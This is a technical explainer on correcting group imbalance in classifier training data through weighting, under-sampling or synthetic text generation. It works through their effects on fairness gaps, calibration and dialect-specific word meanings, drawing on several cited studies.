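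The most direct way to test whether the synthetic texts are useful is to train one model with them and one without, and compare the two on real texts from group B. It also helps to train a third model with duplicated real texts from group B in place of the synthetic ones. If the third model does as well as the one trained with synthetic texts, the improvement came from group B's larger share of the data and not from anything new in the synthetic texts.

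The developer must set the test texts aside before generating anything. Otherwise a paraphrase of a test text could end up in the training data, and the model would score well by recognising the text. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE and similar methods make this mistake. They report that more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth had near-perfect results, which fell sharply when other researchers split the data before generating synthetic examples.

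With only 100 real texts from group B, each one set aside for testing leaves one fewer for the generator to learn from. The developer can reduce this loss by dividing the texts into five sets of 20 and repeating the whole process five times, holding back a different set each time. Every real text is then used for testing once, but the developer has to generate the synthetic texts and train the models five times.

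## How the three corrections compare

Weighting, under-sampling and synthesis would all produce the same training distribution if data were unlimited and the generator were perfect. Let $D_A$ be the distribution of real texts from group A and $D_B$ the distribution of real texts from group B. In the running example, the collected data follow $0.9\,D_A + 0.1\,D_B$, and the target is $0.7\,D_A + 0.3\,D_B$.

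- Weighting multiplies A's part by 0.7/0.9 and B's part by 0.3/0.1, which gives the target directly.
- Under-sampling keeps a random 26% of A's texts. Random deletion doesn't change what A's texts are like, so it leaves $0.233\,D_A + 0.1\,D_B$, which is the target once the shares are rescaled to add up to 1.
- Synthesis adds texts to group B until the data are $0.9\,D_A + 0.386\,D_B$, which also rescales to the target.

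With unlimited data, the model that minimises the average loss depends only on this distribution, so all three corrections lead to the same model. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) proves this for weighting and under-sampling. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, make the same point about weighting and perfect synthesis.

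A real generator produces texts from some other distribution, $G_B$. After synthesis the training data are then

$$0.7\,D_A + 0.078\,D_B + 0.222\,G_B$$

and about three-quarters of what the model learns about group B comes from $G_B$.

### What changes with 1,000 texts

With finite data, the corrections differ in how many real texts they use, how precise their results are and whether they introduce a systematic error. In an earlier example, 10% of texts in group A and 40% in group B mentioned money, so the population share was 19%. Suppose that 50% of the texts generated for group B mention money, instead of 40%.

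| | Weighting | Under-sampling | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real texts from A | 900 | 233 | 900 |
| Real texts from B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Synthetic texts from B | 0 | 0 | 286 |
| Real texts discarded | 0 | 667 | 0 |
| Weight of each text from A | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of each text from B | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective sample size | 692 | 333 | 692 to 1,286 |
| Random error in the estimate | 1.6 points | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
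| Systematic error in the estimate | none | none | 2.2 points |

The random error is the standard error, which is how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. The effective sample size for synthesis would be 692, the same as for weighting, if the synthetic texts were only copies, and 1,286 if they were as good as new real texts. The random error of 1.0 point assumes that the generator does not depend on the 100 real texts.

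Synthesis therefore looks the most precise but gives the worst estimate, because its systematic error would be the same in every sample. It would beat weighting only if the generator's share were within about 6 points of the true 40%. The developer could hardly check whether it was, since an estimate from 100 real texts has a standard error of about 5 points.

Imperfect synthetic records can still be useful. In *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024), adding records generated by a language model steadily lowered a classifier's loss, but adding the real records they replaced lowered it more.

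The table shows how each correction changes the data. It can't be used to predict which model will be fairest, because weights can lose their influence during long training, and deleting records can shift a classifier's boundary in a helpful direction.

### How imbalance creates a gap

Ma and colleagues studied how the make-up of the training data affects the equal opportunity gap. They considered two groups, two labels and a classifier that does not know which group a record comes from. Their starting point is Bayes' rule, written here for a text $x$ that might be a complaint:

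$$\log\frac{P(\text{complaint}\mid x)}{P(\text{other}\mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{complaint})}{P(\text{other})} + \log\frac{P(x\mid\text{complaint})}{P(x\mid\text{other})}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the text is a complaint. If it is above zero, the probability is above 50% and the classifier flags the text. The make-up of the training data can affect both terms on the right.

One cause of a gap is what Ma and colleagues call prevalence imbalance, in which positive labels are rarer in one group. Suppose 40% of A's texts are complaints but only 20% of B's. The odds of a complaint are then 2/3 in A and 1/4 in B, a ratio of 2.67. If the developer adds real complaints from B until 40% of B's texts are complaints, the log-odds for a text $x$ rise by

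$$\log\big(1 + 1.67\,\omega_B(x)\big)$$

where $\omega_B(x)$ is the share of complaints resembling $x$ that came from group B. For a kind of complaint that only group B makes, the odds rise by the full factor of 2.67. A probability of 35% becomes 59%, so the classifier now flags the text. For a kind that only group A makes, nothing changes.

The other cause is group-size imbalance. Suppose both groups use a phrase equally often, but 80% of B's texts that contain it are complaints, compared with 30% of A's. When group B is 10% of the data, 35% of all texts with the phrase are complaints, so the classifier ignores it. When the groups are equal in size, the figure is 55%, so the classifier flags every text that contains the phrase. It then finds more of B's complaints but also flags many harmless texts from A. If the phrase meant the same in both groups, changing their sizes would make no difference,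 which agrees with Asiaee and Aryan's theory.

### What generator error costs

Full balancing adds synthetic records until every combination of group and label is as large as the largest one. Ma and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it reduces the equal opportunity gap by at least

$$K\,(h_{\text{prevalence}} + h_{\text{size}} + h_{\text{class}}) - C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The three $h$ terms measure the gains from equalising the groups' complaint rates, the groups' sizes and the overall numbers of complaints and other texts. $K$ is larger when more positive records lie just below the classifier's threshold and when more of those come from the disadvantaged group. $C$ is another constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the generator error averaged over the enlarged dataset, with real records counted as having zero error.

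In the example with complaint rates of 40% and 20%, the four cells hold 360, 540, 20 and 80 texts. Full balancing adds 1,160 synthetic texts, which make up 54% of the new total. If every cell's generator had an error of 0.1, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.054. Error here means the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and synthetic distributions assign to any set of records. Because the bound contains a square root, the developer would have to cut the generator error to a quarter of its value to halve the penalty.

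A developer can't use the bound to predict the outcome of a particular project, because $K$ and $C$ are unknown in practice. It is also only a lower limit, so balancing might still help when the expression is negative. The conditions are restrictive too, such as requiring that the disadvantaged group have the lower rate of positive labels and be over-represented among the positive records just below the threshold.

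Part of the gain doesn't require any new data. The term $h_{\text{class}}$ adds the same constant to every text's log-odds ($\log 1.5$, or about 0.41, in the example), so the developer could get the same effect by flagging texts at a lower probability.

Ma and colleagues also proved that a classifier trained on fully balanced synthetic data has an error rate within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible, if all four cells count equally. In the real population, where the cells are unequal, a classifier trained on the raw data may be more accurate.

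### Choosing how much to add to each cell

Full balancing is only one possible choice of how many records to add. Ma and colleagues therefore designed Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA), which searches for a better one. It uses cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly holds back a different part of the real data for checking. The method works as follows:

1. Start with no synthetic records.
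2. Try raising or lowering the amount added to one cell at a time.
3. For each option, train a classifier and measure its equal opportunity gap and accuracy on the real records held back.
4. Reject any option that loses too much accuracy compared with no correction. The limit was one percentage point in the main simulation.
5. Accept the remaining option with the smallest gap, provided that it improves on the current gap by a set minimum.
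6. Repeat from step 2. If no single change is good enough, search nearby combinations, and stop if those fail too.

The main simulation had 9,000 training records with 15 features. Group A had 2,000 positive and 3,000 negative records, and group B had 1,000 positive and 3,000 negative. The test set had 5,000 records in each of these four categories. The classifier was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The figures are averages over 200 runs.

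| | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 0.280 | 61.9% |
| Full balancing by weighting | 0.236 | 73.5% |
| Full balancing with SMOTE | 0.214 | 75.6% |
| Full balancing with ADASYN | 0.206 | 75.8% |
| Adaptive weighting | 0.167 | 73.1% |
| Adaptive SMOTE | 0.145 | 75.3% |
| Adaptive ADASYN | 0.153 | 75.2% |

Choosing the right amount of correction mattered more than choosing between weighting and synthetic data. With full balancing, SMOTE left a gap 2.2 percentage points smaller than weighting did, but making the weighting adaptive reduced the weighting gap by 6.9 points. Even the best method left a gap of 14.5 points.

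The accuracy figures come from a balanced test set, so they don't show how accurate the models would be in a population with the original shares. All the models also used a 50% threshold. Since only a third of the training records were positive, lowering that threshold could probably produce some of the improvement over the raw data.

It is less clear why SMOTE beat weighting, since SMOTE uses no outside information about either group. Ma and colleagues suggest that synthesis can fill in sparse regions. Another possible reason is that their simulated data contained extreme values, which interpolation pulls towards the centre.

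*When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (Ma, Lyu and Zhang, 2026) partly explains why rebalancing helps at all. If a model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship between features and labels, adding synthetic records cannot fundamentally improve how it ranks records, except perhaps by reducing random error. If the model is too simple, changing the balance changes which mistakes it makes and can improve the ranking. Weighting alone raised the AUROC of logistic regression on the simulated data from 0.771 to 0.792, so the model was probably too simple for that data.

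In other simulations, Ma and colleagues made the imbalance more extreme, cutting group B to as few as 30 positive records or 60 records in total. The results of balancing then became unstable. With very few positive records from B, the gap under training on the raw data shrank, but only because the classifier missed more positive records in both groups.

Another test used Compas, with two years of reoffending records and men and women as the groups. It compared weighting, SMOTE and a diffusion model, a type of generator that creates records by gradually removing noise. Over 100 random splits of the data, full balancing reduced the average gap with all three methods. The adaptive versions reduced it further, and most of that further reduction came from their first change. SMOTE again did better than weighting, and the diffusion model did about as well as SMOTE or slightly better.

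Ma and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each group to bring the gap below a chosen limit. After this step, models trained on fully balanced data sometimes predicted reoffending less well than models trained on the raw data, while the adaptive methods did better than both. None of these experiments used text or tested under-sampling. Under-sampling would aim for the same distribution as weighting, but these results don't show how much the smaller dataset would have affected predictions.

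### When adding more makes things worse

In an earlier paper, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, worked out when synthetic records help and how many to add. They studied unequal labels rather than unequal groups, and they judged a model by its average loss with both labels counting equally. Adding synthetic records to the rarer label pulls the model away from the best solution by an amount that depends on

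$$\left(\pi_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\nabla\phi + \tilde\pi\,\nabla\psi$$

where $\pi_0$ is the commoner label's share of the enlarged dataset and $\tilde\pi$ is the share of synthetic records. The vector $\nabla\phi$ measures how differently the two labels' records pull on the model's parameters near the best solution, and $\nabla\psi$ measures how differently synthetic and real records of the rarer label pull on them.

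If $\nabla\phi$ is zero, the imbalance isn't moving the model away from the best solution. Synthetic records then typically don't help, and a poor generator makes the model worse. If $\nabla\phi$ isn't zero, full balancing sets $\pi_0$ to one half and removes the effect of the imbalance, but leaves the effect of generator error, $\tilde\pi\,\nabla\psi$, unchanged.

Sometimes a different number of synthetic records makes the effects of the generator's error and the imbalance cancel. In one of Ma and Zhang's examples, records with the common label are centred on 0, real records with the rare label on 1 and synthetic ones on 0.5. Each synthetic record has a quarter of a real one's effect on the model, so the right number is four times what full balancing would add. With 900 common and 100 rare records, that is 3,200 instead of 800. But if the generator's error biases the model in a different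 direction from the imbalance, no number of synthetic records can remove it. Ma and Zhang therefore recommend trying several amounts and choosing the one with the lowest balanced loss on validation data.

Cohen-Inger, Rozenblatt and colleagues (2024) found in *FairUS* that equal counts can increase unfairness. They measured unfairness by averaging the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. On the Compas dataset, adding synthetic records reduced unfairness at first, but adding more increased it again. They then compared three methods on several datasets. Two made the counts equal, using SMOTE or a neural generator, while their own method, FairUS, tuned the number of synthetic records for each label.

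| | No correction | Equal counts, SMOTE | Equal counts, neural generator | Tuned amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas, by race | 0.278 | 0.154 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Bank marketing, by age | 0.227 | 0.043 | 0.127 | 0.021 |
| Nursery admissions, by parents' occupation | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.039 |
| German credit, by sex | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.044 |
| Credit card default, by sex | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
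| Diabetes, by gender | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 | 0.007 |

Equal counts helped where the original difference was large but did harm where it was small. The increases on German credit are well within the variation between runs, but those for credit card default and for the neural generator on diabetes are clearer. In three further comparisons, equal counts reduced the measure in five of six results. Tuning also needed fewer synthetic records, enlarging the datasets by 30% on average instead of 98%.

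The size of the advantage from tuning is uncertain. The published algorithm calculates its scores from the enlarged dataset, with no mention of separate validation data, so the tuning may have partly fitted the data used to judge it.

### A balanced subset against synthetic images

Few studies compare discarding real records with adding synthetic ones. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, using classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest CT slices. They scored each model on ten groups defined by sex and age, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

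| Training data | Average score | Worst group's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 synthetic slices | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 500 real and 40,000 synthetic slices | 0.70 | 0.16 |

Ibrahim and colleagues balanced the synthetic slices by sex, age and diagnosis, with 2,000 in each of 20 cells. They are less clear about what they balanced in the real subset, which they call "class-balanced" in some places, which would mean equal numbers of healthy and infected cases, and "demographically-balanced" in another. They also don't give its size. If they equalised only the diagnoses, we can learn little from the comparison about under-sampling by age or sex.

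The comparison also gives synthesis an advantage, because the generator was trained on another 62,829 real slices that the classifiers were not trained on directly. A developer who had those slices could have added them to the classifiers' training data. The synthetic images may also have been imperfectly balanced by age, since a separate classifier identified the intended age band in only about a third of images from this generator, compared with a fifth expected from guessing.

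Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that adding 40,000 synthetic slices does harm when there are only 500 real ones. But they compare the resulting model with one trained on all 58,499 real slices. They list no model trained on the 500 alone, which might have done even worse. With synthetic slices added, the average score overtook that of the model trained on the full real dataset at about 20,000 real slices.

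The order of training made a much larger difference. When they trained a model on the synthetic slices first and then on 585 real ones, the worst group's score was 0.52, compared with 0.16 when they trained on nearly the same data all at once. They suggest that a model can learn general features from synthetic images and then use real images to correct its boundary. Training in this order worked only when the synthetic data were balanced. When the synthetic slices kept the original group shares, the average score was lower than with training on the full real dataset.

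These results only partly apply to text. The generator learned from tens of thousands of real slices from 644 patients, while the developer in the running example has 100 texts from group B. A text generator also has to reproduce the group's words and opinions, which language models often get wrong, whereas a scan doesn't depend on how a patient describes an illness. Training on synthetic texts first and real texts last would be easy to try, but the study provides no evidence that it would work.

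### When labels are wrong

All three corrections increase the influence of small cells, including any mistakes in them. Suppose one in five texts in each group is a complaint, and labellers mislabel 10% of all texts at random. Then 31% of the texts labelled as complaints are not complaints, because there were four times as many other texts to mislabel. Only 3% of the texts labelled as other are complaints. If the developer makes the four combinations of group and label equal in size, the overall share of wrong labels rises from 10% to about 17%.

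Wrong group labels are a separate problem for all three corrections. In the earlier example, the tool that guesses who wrote each text assigned 125 texts to group B, but 45 of them came from group A. If the developer weights those 125 texts to 30% of the total, texts actually from group B make up only about 21%. Under-sampling to the same shares gives the same result on average. With synthesis, more than a third of the generator's training examples for group B would come from group A.

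*Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* proves, for a simplified model with unlimited data, that random errors in group labels lower worst-group accuracy equally for weighting and under-sampling. Ordinary training is unaffected because it doesn't use group labels. In *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy*, Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar (2025) compared the two methods with correct and with noisy labels, retraining only a network's last layer, and observed that both rely heavily on well-labelled groups. A developer should therefore check the labels in the smallest cells before increasing those cells' influence.

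### Calibration after equalising the outcomes

Many developers equalise the labels as well as the groups. All three corrections then distort the model's probabilities, as already described for SMOTE. A model is calibrated if, for example, 10% of the texts it gives a 10% probability of being complaints are complaints.

Suppose 10% of texts are complaints and the developer raises this share to 50% by any of the three methods. The overall odds of a complaint rise from 1/9 to 1, so by Bayes' rule the log-odds for every text rise by $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

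| True probability | Estimate after equalising |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% |

To correct this, the developer subtracts $\log 9$ from each estimated log-odds. In terms of probabilities, an estimate of $p'$ becomes

$$p = \frac{p'}{p' + 9(1-p')}$$

For other shares, the 9 becomes the odds of a complaint in the training data divided by the odds in the population. A developer who only needs to decide which texts to flag can leave the data alone and lower the original model's threshold to 10%, which is equivalent to equalising the data and flagging texts above 50%.

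*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) used ten datasets covering 605,842 patients to compare models trained on the original data with models trained after under-sampling, duplication or SMOTE had made the outcomes equally common. In one dataset, 11.1% of patients had coronary artery disease, so equalising should raise the predicted log-odds by $\log 8$, or 2.08. The measured overestimates were 2.12 with under-sampling, 2.08 with duplication and 2.05 with SMOTE.

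Equalising hardly changed how well those models ranked patients, with an AUROC of 0.75 or 0.76 in every case. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, worsened from 0.089 to about 0.2. Across all the datasets, Andersen and colleagues found no general improvement in ranking. They recommend training on the original data whenever possible and adjusting the threshold.

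Subtracting a constant from the log-odds doesn't always restore calibration. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues simulated 18 situations with six learning algorithms and four ways of equalising outcomes (*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, 2024; published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2025). In every situation, models trained on uncorrected data were at least as well calibrated as those trained on corrected data. The corrected models overestimated risk, and recalibration could not always fix this. Andersen and colleagues' results for undiagnosed diabetes show one reason. With SMOTE, one model's estimates became far too extreme as well as too high, and subtracting the same amount from every log-odds cannot correct that.

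Equalising the labels within each group causes a further problem when complaint rates differ between groups. If 10% of A's texts and 20% of B's are complaints, it raises the odds of a complaint ninefold in A but only fourfold in B. No single constant corrects both, and a model without information about who wrote a text can't apply a different one to each group. Keeping the labels within each group in their original proportions avoids this problem too.

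## Why equal counts can leave language differences in place

A set of labelled texts can be described by three things: the writer's group $g$, the text $x$ and its label $y$. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(g, x, y) = P(g) \times P(x, y \mid g)$$

The first factor is each group's share of the data, and the second is what each group's texts and labels are like. Weighting, under-sampling and duplicating texts by group change only the first factor. Synthesis does the same, except that generator errors can also change the second. If the developer in the running example raises group B from 10% to 50% of the data, "sick" will still mean praise in the same fraction of B's texts.

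Full balancing equalises the labels within each group as well as the group sizes. The distribution splits into $P(g) \times P(y \mid g) \times P(x \mid y, g)$, and full balancing sets only the first two factors. It doesn't change the third, which is how each group words a complaint or a compliment, so it can still leave a gap, as it did in Ma and colleagues' simulations.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, built an extreme case from images of handwritten digits, which a model had to sort into low and high. Each image belonged to one of two groups. They added noise whose colour revealed the answer in one group but never varied in the other. They then balanced the data so that group and answer were unrelated, but the model still learned to rely on the colour. It was 90% accurate on images like those in its training data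 but 67% accurate on images without the link between colour and answer, and it was almost always wrong on the worst combination of group and answer.

### Differences in frequency and in meaning

Groups can differ in how often they write a given text, $P(x \mid g)$, or in how likely each label is for that text, $P(y \mid x, g)$. The product of these two terms is the group's joint distribution, $P(x, y \mid g)$.

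The verb "prepone" is an example of a difference in frequency. *Far Out* (2026), a test of language models on slang, describes it as a colloquial Indian English word for moving an event to an earlier time. The word will be rare in training data drawn mainly from other varieties of English. Adding more Indian English texts would help a model learn it without harming how the model handles other varieties, because the word has no competing meaning in them.

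Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky (2013), in *Exploring Demographic Language Variations to Improve Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media*, found that women on Twitter were more likely to use "weakness" positively ("Chocolate is my weakness!") and men negatively ("Clearly they know our weakness"). They looked for words that men and women used about equally often, but that appeared alongside positive rather than negative words more often in one gender's tweets than in the other's. They found these differences even though their samples held 400,000 tweets from each gender. The method relies on neighbouring words instead of readers' judgements, and some of its most extreme examples, such as "dogfighting", may be too rare to measure well.

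### One slope for two groups

Suppose the developer wants to predict people's scores on a depression questionnaire from how often they write "I", "me" and "my". The developer rescales both measures to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 within each group. In group A, the predicted score rises by 0.4 for each unit of pronoun use. In group B, pronoun use and depression are unrelated, so the slope is 0.

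A linear model that doesn't know who wrote each text has to use one slope for everyone. Least squares sets it to the covariance of the two measures divided by the variance of pronoun use. Since the averages and variances are the same in both groups, this is simply the average of the two slopes, weighted by group share. If $w$ is group B's share, the pooled slope is

$$b = (1-w) \times 0.4 + w \times 0$$

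Using slope $b$ for a group whose true slope is $\beta_g$ adds $(b - \beta_g)^2$ to the average squared error. The last column of the table shows this excess averaged over the target population, which is 70% A.

| Group B's share of the data | Pooled slope | Excess error, A | Excess error, B | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (raw) | 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.130 | 0.040 |
| 30% (representative) | 0.28 | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.034 |
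| 50% (balanced) | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Balancing cuts B's excess error by more than two-thirds and makes it equal to A's, but the slope is now wrong for both groups. The average error across the population is no lower than with the raw data. The representative dataset gives a slightly lower average, but B's excess error is then over five times A's. These figures would be the same with a million texts in the same shares. A model with a separate slope for each group could remove the excess error entirely.

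The slope of 0.4 is invented and probably too high. With measures scaled this way, the slope equals the correlation, and *Context is Important in Depressive Language* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.19 between first-person pronouns and depression. The difference between groups is more realistic. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives* reports that researchers have linked the use of "I" on social media to depression in White but not Black people.

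### What more data can remove

*Representation Matters* gives a formula for how a group's average loss depends on the amount of data:

$$\text{loss}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

- The first term is error that only the group's own records reduce. Here $n_g$ is the number of those records, $\sigma_g^2$ sets the size of the term and $p$ sets how fast it falls.
- The second term is error that records from any group reduce, such as errors from not knowing the grammar that both groups share. Here $n$ is the total number of records, and $\tau_g^2$ and $q$ play the same roles.
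- The remainder, $\delta_g$, is error that stays however much data the developer collects.

If the developer trains a separate model for each group, the other group's data can't help, so $\tau_g$ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model handles this correctly, $\sigma_g$ is zero and any mix of groups works equally well. Many cases lie in between, such as when words might have the same effects in both groups but the average outcome differs. All the texts then help the model learn the effects of words, but only B's texts help it learn B's average outcome.

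The researchers fitted the formula to Goodreads book reviews, where the model predicts a rating from 1 to 5. With 25,000 reviews each of history and fantasy books, the fitted formula predicts an error of about 0.54 rating points on history reviews. The three terms contribute 0.01, 0.11 and 0.41, so more reviews of either kind would remove little of the error. For fantasy, the estimated remainder is almost zero, but $p$ is only 0.02, so doubling the number of fantasy reviews would shrink the first term by 1.4%. A term that falls so slowly is hard to distinguish from a remainder, and the standard deviation of the estimated remainder is 0.72, more than the whole predicted error.

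The formula also implies that the best dataset for the population average may be neither representative nor balanced. If $p$ is 1 and $\sigma_g^2$ is the same for both groups, the best share for a group that makes up 30% of the population is about 40%, because an extra record reduces error more in the smaller group. In the pronoun example, the best share is exactly 30%. The best counts therefore depend on why the group's error is high.

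The pronoun example also breaks the formula's assumption that extra data from any group never hurts. If B stays at 100 texts while the developer adds texts from A, the pooled slope moves towards 0.4 and B's error grows. *Representation Matters* reports a similar effect in skin images gathered from several studies. The largest study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 were benign. Leaving that study out raised the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

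### Models that infer the group

A defender of balancing could object that the pronoun model is unrealistically simple. A language model reads the whole text, and other words may reveal who wrote it. The model can then learn a separate relation for each group without ever seeing a group label. Its best prediction is an average of the groups' own predictions, weighted by how likely each group is to have written the text:

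$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \sum_g P(g \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}[y \mid x, g]$$

Suppose some wording is nine times as common in group B as in group A. When B is 10% of the data, a text with this wording is equally likely to come from either group, so the best slope for it is 0.2. When the groups are equal in size, the text is 90% likely to come from B. The best slope falls to 0.04, and the excess error on B's texts with this wording falls from 0.040 to 0.0016. The error rises on the few texts from A with the same wording, but raising B's share helps B far more than it did in the linear model.

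In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this view. They trained models on medical images, digits and online comments, keeping the size of each dataset fixed while varying a group's share from 0% to 100%. Accuracy on some groups was the same even when the training data included none of their members. But accuracy on skin photographs from one source was almost 10% lower when the training data included none of them. A group's share mattered most when the pretrained model's internal representations of the two groups were far apart among examples with the same label. Neither a group's scarcity in pretraining nor the model's initial performance on it reliably predicted how much its share mattered.

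In two large radiology models, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of X-ray view raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Alloula and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between representations before paying for more data. Most of the effects they found were modest, and it is unclear how well the measure would work for dialects.

Learning separate relations requires enough examples. A slope estimated from B's 100 texts has a standard error of about 0.1, which adds about 0.01 to the expected squared error. The pooled slope adds 0.130, so 100 texts are plenty for one feature. But each further separate slope adds about another 0.01. If pronouns are the only words whose meaning differs, a model with 13 separate slopes does about as badly for B as the pooled model. With a weaker signal, fewer separate slopes are enough to cancel the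 advantage. If A's slope is 0.19 instead of 0.4, the pooled model's excess error for B is only 0.029, and three separate slopes cancel the advantage. A pretrained language model starts with some knowledge of language, but its pretraining data may include little writing by group B.

Flexibility also can't supply information that the text lacks. A short complaint may contain no clue to who wrote it. The meaning of a remark may depend on whom the writer was addressing or what had just happened. *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024) raises this problem about Facebook posts, which include little context and which people write knowing that others may judge them.

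### Learning curves by group

Before choosing a remedy, the developer needs to know whether group B has too few texts or uses language differently. It helps to plot a learning curve for each group, which shows how the group's error changes as the model is trained on larger and larger subsets of the data. More of B's texts would probably help if B's error is still falling steeply at the end of the curve, but probably not if it has levelled off well above A's.

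Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, studied how more training data affects differences in error between groups. In the Adult income data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the difference between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that differences of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain even with unlimited data. In a dataset of book reviews, the squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and their estimates suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might close the gap.

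A curve can level off even when the groups use language in the same way. Chen and colleagues split a group's error into variance, bias and noise. Variance comes from having too few records, bias from a model too simple to fit the group, and noise from outcomes that the available information can't predict. Bias and noise both leave a curve flat, and so can mislabelled texts. A more flexible model helps to distinguish bias from noise, because it can reduce bias but not noise.

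Extending a curve far beyond the data is also risky. *Representation Matters* used pilot samples of 5,000 Goodreads reviews to choose the best mix of history and fantasy for a dataset of 40,000. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%.

### Training and testing across groups

Another test is to train one model on each group, using the same number of texts, and test both models on both groups. Garimella, Banea and colleagues used this design in *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck* to study how well software labels words in *Wall Street Journal* articles as nouns, verbs and so on. They also trained a third model on an equal mixture of the two groups, and all three training sets had the same number of sentences.

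| Accuracy on | Trained on women's text | Trained on men's text | Trained on an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's text | 95.90% | 95.47% | 95.96% |
| Men's text | 95.03% | 96.08% | 95.47% |

Training on the equal mixture worked best for women's text, but it scored 0.6 points lower on men's text than training on men's text alone. The differences are small, though Garimella and colleagues note that they are comparable to recent advances on this task. Women and men wrote about similar topics, so subject matter is unlikely to explain the pattern.

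It is less clear whether the women's sentences harmed the model's performance on men's text. The mixture contained half as many men's sentences as the men-only set, so a shortage could have caused the same drop. Training a model on only the men's sentences in the mixture would settle the question. If it did better on men's text than the model trained on the whole mixture, the women's sentences would be doing harm, and if it did worse, they would be helping and the model would just need more men's text.

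When groups write about different things, a difference in topic can look like a difference in language. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026) avoids this by expressing each scenario in both Cameroon Pidgin English and Camfranglais, a mixed urban language. Models trained on either variety get the same amount of training and are tested on the same examples, whose scenarios do not appear in the training data. Such data are expensive to create, and this dataset has only 114 examples per variety.

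If a model trained on A does badly on B but one trained on B does well, B's texts contain a usable signal that the model doesn't learn from A's. If both models do badly on B, B's texts may hold little information about the outcome, or the models may be too weak to find it. Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, argues that researchers should fine-tune stronger models before concluding that a group's language carries no signal.

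### Testing whether words mean different things

An interaction term tests directly whether a feature indicates different things in different groups. The developer fits

$$y = a + b\,x + c\,B + d\,(x \times B)$$

where $B$ is 1 for writers in group B and 0 for others. In the pronoun example, $b$ is 0.4, $c$ is 0 and $d$ is −0.4. The coefficient $c$ allows the groups to have different averages, but only $d$ allows them to have different slopes. Simply telling a model who wrote each text may therefore not be enough. Volkova and colleagues found that a plain indicator of gender did not significantly improve their sentiment classifiers. Adding features for words that men and women use differently raised F1 by between 0.5% and 5% of its previous value.

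With 900 texts from A and 100 from B, the standard error of $d$ is about $\sqrt{1/900 + 1/100}$, or 0.105. A difference of 0.4 would be almost four standard errors and easy to detect. A difference of 0.19 would be only 1.8 standard errors, so the test would often miss it. Deleting A's texts until the groups are equal would raise the standard error to 0.14, so the developer should run this test before under-sampling. Testing many words produces false alarms, about 50 for every 1,000 words at the usual 5% threshold.

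A neural network has no single slope to compare. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers an alternative that works with any model. To apply it here, the developer trains a classifier to tell group A's texts from group B's, giving the groups equal weight, and then weights each text by the classifier's estimated probability that it came from the other group. This emphasises texts that either group might have written and gives both groups the same mix of texts.

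Suppose the model's error rate is 20% on all of A's texts, 22% on the shared mix with A's labels, 30% on the shared mix with B's labels and 32% on all of B's texts. The 12-point gap between the groups splits into 2, 8 and 2 points. The 8 points arise because similar texts have different labels in the two groups, which could reflect a difference in meaning or in how strictly people labelled them. The other 4 points arise because the groups write different texts. If the dialects are so distinct that few texts could have come from either group, the 8-point figure will be unreliable.

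### Remedies beyond counts

| Finding | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| B's error is still falling as its texts increase | More texts from B | Collecting and labelling texts, with shrinking returns |
| Texts from B predict B's outcomes well, and texts from A do not | Group-specific terms or models | Knowing or inferring the group whenever the model is in use |
| Even many texts from B predict B's outcomes poorly | Different features | Finding out which features are informative |
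| The outcome depends on circumstances the texts don't record | New data from another setting | Time, money and people's privacy |

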